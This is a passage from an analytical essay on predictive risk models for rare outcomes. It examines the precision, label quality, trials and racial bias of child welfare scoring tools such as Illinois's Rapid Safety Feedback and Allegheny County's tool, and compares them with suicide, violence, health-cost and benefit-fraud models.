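The same uncertainty affects the use of injury deaths to test for racial bias. *Preventable Injury Deaths* (Putnam-Hornstein, 2012) compared substantiation rates in California with each racial group's excess deaths from injury. Relative to those deaths, agencies substantiated maltreatment no more often for Black children than for White children, and the study found no evidence of systematic bias in substantiation. The comparison is a fair test only if injury deaths reflect maltreatment equally well in both groups. If dangerous housing or traffic caused more of the excess deaths among Black children, the comparison could hide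 bias.

### What hospital records miss

Most violence against children never produces a medical record. *Medical treatment following victimization in a national sample of children and youth* (2022) used US surveys of 8,503 children, 5,187 of whom reported some exposure to violence. Only 3.4% of the full sample had ever had a medical visit because of violence, or about one in 18 of those exposed. In *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants*, 70% of the infants diagnosed with maltreatment had no earlier documented injury.

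Hospitals also treat maltreated children without recording the maltreatment. *An external validation of coding for childhood maltreatment* (John, McGregor and colleagues, 2023) checked medical codes for 2,205 Welsh children whom specialists had assessed for suspected maltreatment. The specialists had confirmed maltreatment in 553 cases. Hospital admission codes that explicitly named maltreatment identified 9% of these within a year of the assessment. A much broader set of codes, searched over the whole period, identified 28%.

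More than half of the cases that the explicit codes missed had no hospital admission in the year before or after the assessment. When hospitals admitted a child, staff often coded the injury, such as a superficial head wound, but not its cause. Only 0.6% of the children without confirmed maltreatment had an explicit code.

Explicit codes in family doctors' records identified a larger share of confirmed cases (43%), largely because those records included decisions by child protection agencies. Without the codes for those decisions, the figure fell to 19%. Including agency decisions can therefore make a medical record more complete but less independent of the agency, which weakens premise 1.

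Missing cases do not distort a relative risk if hospitals miss the same share among high-scoring and low-scoring children. But closer attention to high-scoring children would inflate the relative risk, as it would with agency records.

Unequal recording is plausible, because doctors look harder for injuries when they already suspect maltreatment. Lee and colleagues point out that only children suspected of being maltreated receive a full set of skeletal X-rays, which can reveal rib fractures that doctors would otherwise miss. A known history with the child welfare agency could prompt that suspicion. Race may also affect it. MDedge's *Clinicians more likely flag Black kids injuries abuse* reports on a 2024 study that found a racial difference.

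Using only the most suspicious injuries would exclude some doubtful cases but leave very few injuries to study. In the English data, 59% of chest fractures in babies under six months had codes suggesting possible maltreatment, but chest fractures at all ages made up only 4% of the admissions with such codes.

Injury checks also test how well a model predicts violence better than how well it predicts neglect, which accounts for most confirmed maltreatment. *Risk of Fatal Injury in Young Children Following Abuse Allegations* (Putnam-Hornstein, Cleves and colleagues, 2013) found that children reported for physical abuse died of intentional injuries at five times the rate of those reported for neglect, but had a lower risk of fatal accidents. A model could therefore predict assaults well and still give low scores to children whose parents leave them hungry or without medical care.

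Training a model directly on medical diagnoses would not solve these problems. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model that flagged 98.5% of children with a maltreatment diagnosis but also 90.5% of those without one. Its AUC was 0.62. The diagnoses it was trained to predict were also incomplete.

### Predicting deaths in Illinois

Illinois tried to predict severe harm directly with Rapid Safety Feedback, a tool from the nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its for-profit partner, Mindshare Technology. Eckerd had developed it in Hillsborough County, Florida, according to the Chronicle of Social Change article *Illinois drops Rapid Safety Feedback predictive analytics tool*. In Illinois, the tool scored children reported to the hotline from 1 to 100. The state's Department of Children and Family Services described the score as a child's risk of death or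 severe injury within two years.

The department ended the program in December 2017. Department director Beverly Walker said it "didn't seem to be predicting much" (WCBU, *DCFS Ends Predictive Program*, 2017). More than 4,100 children had a stated probability of at least 90%, and 369 had one of 100%, according to Chicago Tribune figures quoted in *DCFS says it’s scrapping predictive analytics program* (Miller, 2017). The alerts overwhelmed caseworkers.

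These numbers could not have been real probabilities. If they had been, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 children would have died or suffered severe injury within two years. Chapin Hall's *Systemic Challenges at Illinois DCFS Contribute to Oversight Lapses* reports that 1,750 children died of abuse or neglect nationwide in 2016. Illinois has about 4% of the US population, which suggests about 140 such deaths there over two years. Even if all of those children had been among the 4,100, only 3.4% of the alerts would have preceded a death. Including severe injuries would raise that figure, but almost certainly not to 90%.

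In Eckerd Connects' *Response Chicago Tribune story*, the vendor's spokesperson said that the scores showed how closely a case matched past cases of death or severe maltreatment, and did not defend them as probabilities. The spokesperson called the wording on the state's portal confusing and said that the company had corrected it as soon as it learned of the problem.

A score of this kind can be high even when the risk is low. Suppose 0.1% of children have the outcome, and developers train a model on equal numbers of children with and without it. After the correction for rebalanced data, a score of 90% would correspond to a true risk of about 0.9%. Eckerd did not explain in its statement how it trained the model, so this example only illustrates how such a gap could arise.

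Eckerd also pointed out that the 4,100 cases were less than 3% of the more than 150,000 it had analyzed over two years. That is a reasonable size for a priority group, and a ranking can be useful even if its probabilities are wrong. But to judge the ranking, the state would need to know what share of the deaths and severe injuries occurred among those 4,100 cases, which the vendor's reply does not give.

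Critics also cited deaths that the tool had missed. Semaj Crosby, aged 17 months, did not have a high-risk score, although the department had investigated her family for abuse at least 10 times before she died in April 2017. A few missed deaths are weak evidence against a model, since about three-quarters of deaths and near-deaths also fell outside Hello Baby's top 5%. But a family with so many investigations should have been among the easier ones to identify.

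Faulty records may be part of the reason. Eckerd said the department had acknowledged multiple errors in the data it supplied. The Associated Press (2017) reported that, after ending the program, the department sought to change how it indexed and linked investigations and considered asking for a law letting it keep records of unproven allegations. If the model's data left out a family's earlier investigations, its low score for that family would be weak evidence about whether a model with fuller records could predict such deaths.

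Rosholm and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation in which Rapid Safety Feedback did not reduce severe maltreatment among children already known to a state agency. The model may have flagged the wrong children, or the extra reviews may have failed to make the right ones safer.

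## Whether an imprecise score can still improve decisions

Illinois caseworkers received thousands of alerts, nearly all of them false. A better model would still raise many false alarms, because most flags for a rare outcome are wrong even when the model ranks children well. Critics can therefore object to such scores in general:

1. Most of the families a score flags will not have the outcome.
2. A flag harms the family.
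3. Flagging therefore does more harm than good.

Premise 1 is true for Hello Baby, where about four in five flags are wrong. It is false for children who received the highest score, 20, on Allegheny County's hotline tool, because the county removed about 55% of them from their homes. The premise also depends on counting every family whose child stayed at home as wrongly flagged, although some of those families needed help.

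Whether premise 2 is true depends on what the agency does after the score flags a family. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises, because a large benefit to a few children can outweigh a small harm to many families. And an agency that stops using the score still has to choose families some other way, and may make more mistakes.

### The level of risk that justifies acting

Suppose a flag has a probability p of being right. Acting on a correct flag brings a benefit B, and acting on a false alarm brings a cost C. Acting is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives a threshold:

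act when p > C ÷ (C + B)

If a false alarm does as much harm as a correct flag does good, the threshold is 50%. An agency adopts this threshold, perhaps without noticing, when it judges a score by the number of correct predictions. If a correct flag does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is 10%.

Hello Baby's flag leads to an offer that parents can decline. A false alarm wastes staff time and may offend or worry a family. A flag on the hotline tool can lead to an investigation that parents did not ask for, in which an investigator visits the home and talks to teachers and relatives. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) reports that when a formal investigation confirms maltreatment in a county in the western United States, the state usually puts the finding on a registry, which can bar the person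 found responsible from certain jobs.

The table applies the rule to both kinds of flag, using invented costs and benefits.

| | Voluntary offer of help | Investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm | 1 | 10 |
| Benefit of a correct flag | 19 | 30 |
| Threshold | 5% | 25% |
| Net result per 1,000 flags at 19.9% precision | +2,980 | −2,040 |
| Net result per 1,000 flags at 47.6% precision | +8,520 | +9,040 |

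Under these assumptions, Hello Baby's precision of 19.9% is easily high enough to justify offering families help, but not to justify investigating them. The hotline tool's high-risk rule has a precision of 47.6%, which is high enough to justify either an offer of help or an investigation.

The benefit of a correct flag depends on how well the agency's response works. If home visits prevented only a fifth as much harm as the table assumes, the benefit would fall from 19 to 3.8 and the threshold would rise to 21%, which Hello Baby's flags would narrowly miss. If a service had no benefit at all, no level of precision could justify it.

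When an outcome is rarer, the benefit of a correct flag must be much larger to justify the false alarms. About 0.8% of the children in Hello Baby's top group died or nearly died. If preventing those events were the only aim, the benefit of a correct flag would have to be at least 124 times the harm of a false alarm. Because a child could die, many people would accept 124 unneeded offers of help for each child in such danger, but far fewer would accept 124 needless investigations.

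An agency should check whether the families nearest the cut-off meet its risk threshold, because they are at lower risk than the flagged group as a whole. In the 2014 New Zealand study, 18.1% of the children in the top 20% of scores later had a finding of maltreatment, but the rates calculated from the study's counts are 25.5% in the top tenth and 10.8% in the second tenth. An agency with a threshold of 15% should therefore flag only the top 10%, even though the average rate for the top 20% is above 15%.

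The rule has two serious limits. First, it requires an estimate of the risk of harm that the agency could prevent, but these scores estimate the risk that a child will be removed from home. Second, it adds up harms and benefits that fall on different people. Parents who undergo a needless investigation gain nothing from the protection of someone else's child, and a critic can accept the arithmetic but deny that the benefit to that child makes up for the harm to those parents. This objection is much weaker when families can refuse the agency's involvement.

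### Simple rules as an alternative

Without a model, a program for newborns might choose families by poverty or the mother's age. In the Hello Baby data, children chosen by such rules died or nearly died about three times as often as other children, compared with 5.5 times as often for the model's top 5%. With the same number of places, the simple rules would reach 12 to 14 of the roughly 93 children who died or nearly died, and the model would reach about 21. All of these methods have a precision below 1%, so low precision alone is no reason to prefer a simple rule.

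The model's advantage is clearer for removals. About 28% of births were eligible for Medicaid. Even if every removed child had come from that group, choosing eligible families at random would give a precision of at most 6.5% (1.813% ÷ 0.28), compared with the model's 19.9%.

These rules are weak baselines, however. A short checklist combining poverty, age and a few facts about earlier reports might recover much of the model's advantage over them, and parents would find it easier to understand and challenge.

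### Staff judgment as an alternative

Hotline workers already decide which reports to investigate, and they make mistakes too. Haim and Vaithianathan found that screening decisions in the western county failed to predict which children the agency would remove within two years. Screening by risk score would have predicted removals better. Vaithianathan also helped develop Allegheny's models.

The comparison favors the model because the staff were not trying to predict removal. They had to decide whether the current allegation, which the model does not use, met the legal standard for a response. Removal is also an agency decision, so the comparison cannot show which method better identifies children in danger.

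Another investigation may not help even when a child's risk is high. In *Better Together?*, a field experiment in a large Colorado county, Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report that 30% of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year. Many also had open cases. Without access to scores, staff investigated high-scoring and low-scoring children at about the same rate. This may have been sound judgment if staff knew that another visit would add little for some of the high-scoring families.

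Rosholm and colleagues compared their Danish model with caseworkers' decisions and concluded that it could reduce errors and identify children at risk earlier. The errors they counted were in predicting removal, which again depends on agency decisions. High-scoring children also had more fractures and other problems later, even when the agency had taken no action. This is better evidence, and it suggests that the model picked out some children whom caseworkers had overlooked. But caseworkers did not see the scores, so the study could not show whether the scores would have improved their decisions.

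### Randomized trials

Grimon and Mills did give staff the scores. For 17 months from November 2020, teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The researchers randomly assigned each household to have its children's scores available to the team or hidden, and a household kept its assignment if someone reported it again. The trial covered 4,681 children. The score predicted removal within two years with an AUC of 0.76, about the same as Allegheny's second version.

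The study's main outcomes came from statewide hospital records, which makes it the best evidence on whether a deployed score protects children. Visits were counted only from 30 days after the report, so that medical checks prompted by an investigation would not be mistaken for new harm.

| Hospital outcome | Without scores | Change with scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −21% | 0.068 |
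| Visits related to drugs or alcohol per 100 children | 7.9 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Visits coded as maltreatment per 100 children | 1.2 | −16% | 0.585 |
| Combined harm index | 0 (average) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the scores had no effect. The 95% interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%, so a large benefit and no benefit are both possible. The harm index averages six types of visit, and all six became less common. The researchers chose the six types in advance, but not how to combine them. When they instead counted each visit once, the fall was 13%, with a p-value of 0.10.

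For 11% of the children assigned to have scores, the team tried to look up the score but the system was temporarily unavailable. Those children did about as well as the children whose scores were hidden, which supports the conclusion that seeing the scores had a real effect.

Staff seem to have achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and having it did not lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. Children they decided not to investigate had less harm afterward than uninvestigated children did when staff had no score. The share of investigated children in whom investigators found an injury rose from 6% to about 11%, although the agency's own staff recorded those injuries.

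Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved staff from piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation. Meeting notes give some support for this. When scores were available, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody, and for children with more history, they more often distinguished past events from current ones. If this explanation is right, the precision of a flag is a poor measure of the tool's value, since staff were not using the score as a flag. In that case, a simple reminder to review the family's history might have worked as well, but the trial did not test one.

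The trial also provides weak evidence on racial disparities. Among children with below-median scores, staff without the tool were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while staff with the tool investigated both groups at similar rates. Only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities, but the researchers traced that result to a software problem. The corrected estimates still point toward smaller disparities but are not statistically significant.

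*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a score later in the process and randomized 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who saw the score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and provided them with more services. Decisions about lower-risk children changed little, and later referrals for maltreatment fell.

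Placements and services are agency decisions, so the increase in them shows that supervisors responded to the score, but not that children were safer. Later referrals are better evidence of safety because they usually start with someone outside the agency. However, foster care may reduce reports simply because the child no longer lives at home. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

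The two trials suggest that a score can work in different ways. Staff in Colorado investigated no more high-scoring children than before, while supervisors in Northampton County did more for the children ranked highest. Precision matters directly when a score prompts more action, as it did in Northampton County, because each wrong flag can lead to an intervention the family would otherwise have avoided.

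### Allegheny County before and after the tool

Allegheny County introduced its tool for all eligible reports at once, so researchers can only compare the periods before and after. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 general protective services reports from 2010 to September 2019. They counted a report as missed if the county closed it and then removed a child within six months. The table shows each type of error as a share of all reports. A report counts as involving a Black child if any child on it is Black.

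| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, then a removal | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| Investigated, no removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Missed cases fell by about 3 per 1,000 reports for both Black and White children, and both kinds of apparently unnecessary investigation also became less common. The researchers conclude that decisions improved for both groups.

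Every measure in the table is an agency decision, and an investigation that ends without a removal may still have been useful, for example if it led to services. As a check, the researchers looked at child protective services reports, which the county must investigate and for which screeners do not use the score. Both kinds of unnecessary investigation became more common among those reports, so a general change in investigators' standards probably does not explain the improvement. This check cannot be done for missed cases, because the county never closes such reports without investigating.

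The averages hide a trade-off among reports scoring 18 to 20, which the tool usually sends for investigation by default. In this group, the county missed fewer removals but carried out more investigations that ended without a removal. Whether that was an improvement depends on the relative harms in the threshold rule. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that it probably was, because a missed case leaves a child in a dangerous home.

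They also found that the gap between the county's investigation rates for Black and White reports narrowed by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9. Year-by-year estimates suggest that the overall gap later widened, but the improvement among high-scoring reports lasted. The gap in removals within three months fell by about half in the comparison using child protective services reports as a control group, but that estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

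An evaluation from Stanford University covers a later version of the tool. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, compared about 31,000 children reported before the county had any tool with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. Among their findings for general protective services reports, after statistical adjustment:

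- The chance of an investigation rose by about 2 percentage points, almost entirely among children whom the tool labeled high-risk.
- The chance that an investigated child's family was accepted for services fell by 8 points.
- The chance of a new report within 180 days fell by 1.2 points after an investigation and by 1.4 points after a closed report.
- The chance of removal within 180 days of an investigated report fell by 2.7 points.

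Investigations and removals are agency decisions, and new reports depend on who sees the child. Much of the later period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when school closures could have reduced reporting. The county also changed other policies between the two periods, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince say they cannot fully separate the effects of those changes from the tool's.

Child protective services reports again provide a rough control. Removals after those reports fell by 1.5 points, so the tool might explain only the 1.2-point difference. The fall in services is also hard to interpret. If the tool had directed investigators to families in greater need, more of those families should have received services, unless the county was rationing services more strictly.

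### A million investigations in eight states

Results from one county may not apply elsewhere. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) analyzed 1,028,074 reports from 121 counties in eight states that adopted scores between 2016 and 2019. Staff in these counties used the scores during investigations, after deciding which reports to investigate. In 116 of the counties, the tool was Rapid Safety Feedback, which Illinois abandoned. Eiermann matched children investigated in the year after adoption with similar children investigated in the same county in the year before it.

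After the tools were adopted, the share of investigations that confirmed maltreatment fell by 0.8 percentage points, or about 4% of the earlier rate. It fell by 0.8 points for Black children and 1.2 points for Hispanic children, but did not clearly change for White children. Among the tenth of children at highest risk, the confirmation rate rose by 2.1 points. Eiermann did not have the tools' scores and estimated each child's risk separately, so this group only approximates the children whom the tools flagged.

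These two results are hard to reconcile. The estimates for each tenth of the risk distribution average a rise of about 0.3 points, while the overall estimate is a fall of 0.8. Eiermann matched the children separately for each analysis, which may explain the difference but also suggests that the overall fall depends heavily on the choice of matches.

Eiermann found no sign that the tools protected children from further maltreatment. The share of children with another confirmed case within 12 months rose by 1.3 percentage points, although a placebo test with a false adoption date gave reason for caution in blaming the tools. Agencies decide which cases are confirmed, so the rise could mean that more children were maltreated or that agencies watched families more closely after a high score.

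### How staff respond to scores

A score cannot improve decisions if staff ignore it. In February 2019, Douglas County, Colorado, began a year-long randomized trial of a score it had developed with the Centre for Social Data Analytics, a New Zealand research group, according to the Centre's *Douglas County Decision Aid*. The county also filmed some screening meetings for researchers. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts covering 207 reports, some of which went to teams that could see the score.

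The researchers found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had planned to close a report of physical abuse, but a score of 16 led them to reconsider some unexplained cuts. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues who were already assessing the family.

Teams welcomed scores that agreed with their view and usually explained away those that didn't. One team closed a report with a score of 19 because the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Teams found mid-range scores unhelpful, and one worker called them "useless".

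The screen also showed the probability of removal for each score, from under 5% for scores below 9 to 35% for a score of 20. An agency could have used the score well by setting a threshold based on those probabilities, but the teams did not follow that rule. They discussed only the score from 1 to 20, as did the teams in Grimon and Mills's trial.

The study's outcome is a screening decision, so its results cannot show whether staff were right to resist the model. Some of their reasons were good. The model could not use the current report, and its score might include old allegations against a parent the child no longer lived with. Other reasons were guesses about how the model worked.

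The timing of the score may help explain why Grimon and Mills found a benefit. Staff in Douglas County looked at the score after reaching an initial decision, which they then tended to defend. In the later trial, staff looked at it after hearing the allegation but before they finished deliberating. The studies differed in other ways too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Haim and Vaithianathan's study also suggests that staff make limited use of scores. In the western county, a technical fault meant that teams meeting in the morning could see scores but teams meeting in the afternoon could not. Using about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, the researchers estimated that access to scores slightly reduced investigations of low-risk families and moved some cases to a less intrusive assessment. The effects faded over time, and higher-risk reports were unaffected.

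This evidence is weak, and all the outcomes it measures are agency decisions. After the county introduced the tool, morning teams chose to investigate or assess 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%. The researchers did not know which earlier reports went to morning teams, so they could not measure how much of that gap existed before the tool. In simple averages, teams that used the score took up more cases involving low-risk families, but in the adjusted estimates they took up fewer.

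### Why trials struggle with rare outcomes

A trial needs enough harmful events to distinguish a real improvement from chance. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a rate of p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level. The number of children they need in each arm of the trial is roughly:

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies this to a one-fifth reduction, using rates from Hello Baby's data. The last column assumes about 13,100 births a year, as in those data, which would put about 660 in the top 5%.

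| Outcome and population | Rate | Children per arm | Years to enroll both arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal before age three, all births | 1.8% | About 19,300 | 3 |
| Removal before age three, top 5% | 19.9% | About 1,450 | 4 |
| Death or near-death, all births | 0.18% | About 199,000 | 30 |
| Death or near-death, top 5% | 0.8% | About 44,000 | 130 |

Limiting a trial to flagged families reduces the number of children needed, but also the number available. It is still the better design for testing a service that only flagged families receive. The top 5% accounted for 54% of removals, so cutting removals in that group by a fifth would cut the total by only 11%. Detecting an 11% reduction among all births would take about 70,000 children per arm, or roughly 11 years of births.

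A trial that randomizes access to a score has the same dilution problem, because the score can help a child only if it changes what staff do, and most decisions would have been the same without it. Siblings' outcomes are also related, so 4,681 children provide less information than 4,681 unrelated children would.

Grimon and Mills measured hospital visits because they are much more common than removals. Only about 2% of the children in their trial were removed, and the trial had roughly a 20% chance of detecting a 15% change in removals. The fact that it didn't detect a change is therefore almost no evidence that the score had no effect on removals. The drawback of using hospital visits is that many of them had nothing to do with maltreatment.

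Small trials can also exaggerate benefits, because when the true effect is modest, only an unusually large estimate will reach statistical significance. Grimon and Mills found that access to the score reduced the share of children with the most extreme levels of harm by 60%, from about 1.5% to 0.6%. They had not planned that analysis, and it is based on roughly 50 children, so a larger trial would probably find a smaller effect.

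## The same problems with other rare events

Other fields combine rare outcomes and doubtful labels in different ways, so they help to show how much damage each one does.

| Event | How common it is | What creates the label |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | About 1 in 10,000 people a year | A death record |
| Violence | Under 10% of people with mental disorders | Usually a police, court or hospital record |
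| Complex health needs | Common | Spending on the patient's care |
| Benefit fraud | Unknown | An investigator's judgment |

### Suicide

A suicide leaves a death record whether or not any agency knew the person. Officials may classify some suicides as accidents, but the label does not depend on an earlier decision to investigate. If poor labels were the main cause of low precision, suicide models should be much more precise than child welfare models.

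*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 53 studies covering 35 million records. In studies that followed a group of people over time, models that predicted suicide had an average recall of 45% and an average false positive rate of 5%. At the average prevalence of 0.7%, that gave a precision of 6%.

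Even 6% is too high for most settings. Two of the 12 precision estimates behind it, 38% and 26%, come from Danish studies whose design raised the share of people in their samples who died by suicide to about 5%. Seven of the other ten estimates were below 2%, and five of those were 0.3%.

The table gives the precision that Spittal and colleagues calculated for two flags. One is about as informative as these models, with a likelihood ratio of 10, and the other is five times as informative.

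| Outcome and population | Prevalence over one year | Precision, ratio of 10 | Precision, ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after discharge from psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 4.8% | 20.1% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 16.9% | 50.5% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for it | 16% | 65.6% | 90.5% |

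In the general population, even the better flag would be wrong 199 times out of 200. For a flag to be right half the time, the odds of suicide would have to be about 10,000 times higher among flagged people than in the general population. To achieve this, a model that identified half of all suicides could wrongly flag only one in 20,000 other people.

Researchers can make precision look much higher by choosing whom to study. In a case-control study, they choose how many people with and without the outcome to include, so they set the prevalence themselves. Spittal and colleagues include a Turkish study by Cansel and others that compared people who had attempted suicide with healthy people. Cases made up 45% of the sample, and precision was 83.5%. The flag's likelihood ratio was 6.2, so its precision would be about 9% in the general population, where about 1.5% of people harm themselves in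 a year.

Case-control studies of self-harm also had a higher average AUC than cohort studies (0.93 compared with 0.80). A likely reason is that patients in crisis are easier to tell apart from healthy volunteers than from other patients. Prevalence cannot explain the gap, because AUC does not depend on it.

Precision also falls when clinicians need a prediction for the next few days, because fewer people die in a shorter period. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* tested a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. The 5% of patients with the highest predictions included 45% of those who died by suicide within 180 days and 41% of those who died within seven. Recall was similar for both periods, but precision fell from 1.6% to 0.2%. Even if the flagged 5% had included everyone who died by suicide, precision would have been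 only about 3.6% over 180 days and 0.5% over seven (the observed precision divided by recall).

*Suicide risk assessment* (2026) applies the calculation to a single day. Its modeled figures for recently discharged patients suggest about 77 false alarms for each correct warning when the prediction covers a year, and at least 4,600 when it covers one day.

Experts disagree about what clinicians should do with such models. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the models are too inaccurate for screening or allocating treatment. They recommend that hospitals assess the needs of every patient they treat for self-harm and offer all of them effective aftercare, partly because the models class as low-risk more than half of the people who later harm themselves or die by suicide.

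In *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) reviewed 167 models, including simpler regression models, and reached a more favorable view. They call blanket criticism of the models' performance "not evidence-based". When researchers tested models on new data, the median AUC was 0.81, similar to that of models for heart and lung disease.

That comparison is weak evidence of usefulness, since suicide is much rarer than heart disease and AUC does not reflect the difference. Seyedsalehi and colleagues make a better argument when they note that mental health services have limited resources, which clinicians now allocate by subjective judgment. An imprecise flag may also be good enough for an inexpensive intervention. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation of tests with a false positive rate of 5%, in which active contact and follow-up could be cost-effective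 if recall was at least 17%, and cognitive behavioral therapy if recall was at least 36%. The average suicide model meets both conditions.

The disagreement is therefore partly about whether services have to ration this help. A hospital has little use for a flag if it can follow up everyone it treats for self-harm, but if it can follow up only a few, it needs some way to choose them.

According to Seyedsalehi and colleagues, developers assessed calibration, or whether the predicted probabilities were accurate, for only 15 of the 167 models. They rebalanced the training data for 41 models but corrected the probabilities afterward for only one of them. Five models ranked cases adequately and were adequately calibrated in tests on new data. Of these five, the models that predict suicide deaths after medical visits still overestimated risk two- to fourfold among the 0.5% of cases with the highest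 predictions.

Good death records do not improve a model if its developers exclude the people who died. Some developers of models for nonfatal self-harm excluded everyone who had died by suicide, much as Hello Baby's developers excluded children who died. Such a model estimates a patient's risk of self-harm assuming that the patient will not die by suicide.

Restricting a model to a higher-risk group raises precision, as the table shows. *Navigating extreme class imbalance in suicide risk prediction* (2026) notes that some models for narrow groups, such as veterans or people with chronic psychiatric conditions, have performed reasonably well, but that a general score that is precise and identifies most cases "remains elusive".

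### Violence

Violence is more common than suicide among psychiatric patients, so low prevalence limits precision less. If 5% of a group became violent, a flag with a likelihood ratio of 10 would have a precision of about 34%. But the labels are worse, because a record of criminal violence usually requires a victim or witness to come forward and the police to act, and much violence between partners has no other witnesses.

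*Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviews 38 studies of 40 models, covering about 2.4 million people. It includes only "black box" models, such as neural networks and random forests, whose workings are hard to follow. The outcome was criminal violence in 26 of the studies, and violence by hospital inpatients or violent behavior in general in the others. Ward staff probably see most assaults by inpatients, so records of inpatient violence may be more accurate than police records.

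Reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The lower figure is similar to the average for suicide models, and the upper one would be an almost perfect ranking. There are several reasons to doubt the highest results:

- Half of the models had fewer than 10 cases of violence for each predictor, which risks overfitting. The guideline that the reviewers used calls for more than 20 with such methods.
- In six studies, some predictors may have been part of the definition of the outcome, in which case the model partly predicted something it already knew.
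- Only three studies tested a model on data from another place or period, and one of those found that it did not transfer well.
- When a study compared several models, the reviewers recorded the one that performed best.

Overall, Kozhevnikova and colleagues rated 31 of the 38 studies at high risk of bias and three at low risk.

Tests on new data matter because even a widely used model can fail them badly. Liu and colleagues describe an outside test of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

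Only eight of the violence studies reported calibration, which is a serious gap because the share of people with the outcome varied widely across the training data. Based on counts in the review, about 0.5% of people in the studies of violent reoffending had the outcome, compared with 61% in the two studies of extremism. Without a correction for prevalence, a model trained on the extremism data would greatly overstate risk in a population where extremists were rare.

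### Health need measured by spending

US health systems that choose patients for extra care by predicted medical costs often use commercial models. Spending may be a poor measure of need. Rarity and missing labels are not the main problem here, because chronic illness is common and insurers record spending on every insured patient.

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one such model at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for its program and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

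Measured against its label, the model was well calibrated for both groups. Measured against health, it was not.

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost the next year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At the same score, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia. This was because the health system spent less on them for the same level of illness, an average of $1,801 less a year among patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that practical barriers to care, mistrust and discrimination could all contribute. The model did not use race as a predictor, but it still produced this disparity because it accurately predicted spending that was already unequal.

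Simpler checks would have missed this. Average spending was higher for Black patients ($8,442, compared with $7,540), because they were sicker on average. They also made up 17.7% of the patients whom the hospital automatically identified, but only about 12% of the sample. Someone who looked only at those shares might have concluded that the model favored them.

The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. A retrained model might not produce the same share, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which a model would have to predict.

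According to Chicago Booth, the model's manufacturer later confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers to retrain the model to predict a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. HealthExec gives the reduction as 84%. By either figure, changing the label removed most of the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score, so the new model must have ranked many patients differently.

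This is the clearest evidence that a label can determine who is in the highest-risk group. The researchers could show this because the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results gave them a second measure of need. A child welfare agency has no comparable measure of maltreatment for every child. The likely direction of the error also differs. Health records understated Black patients' needs because those patients received less care, whereas critics of child welfare scores argue that agencies watch Black families more closely and therefore record more about them.

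Cost was an understandable choice of label. The program was partly meant to save money, and the Society of Actuaries used cost prediction to judge the 10 most widely used models. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that developers could instead predict avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, or the number of active chronic conditions. Each choice would favor different patients, so the health system has to decide what the program is for before it can judge which label is best.

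### Benefit fraud in Amsterdam

Fraud models have a problem similar to the one in child welfare, because a case usually has a label only if someone investigated it. In 2021, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model for choosing which social assistance applications needed a closer look. According to the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city trained the model on past applications, and the model used 15 data points about each applicant. An employee of the city's enforcement department then checked the results.

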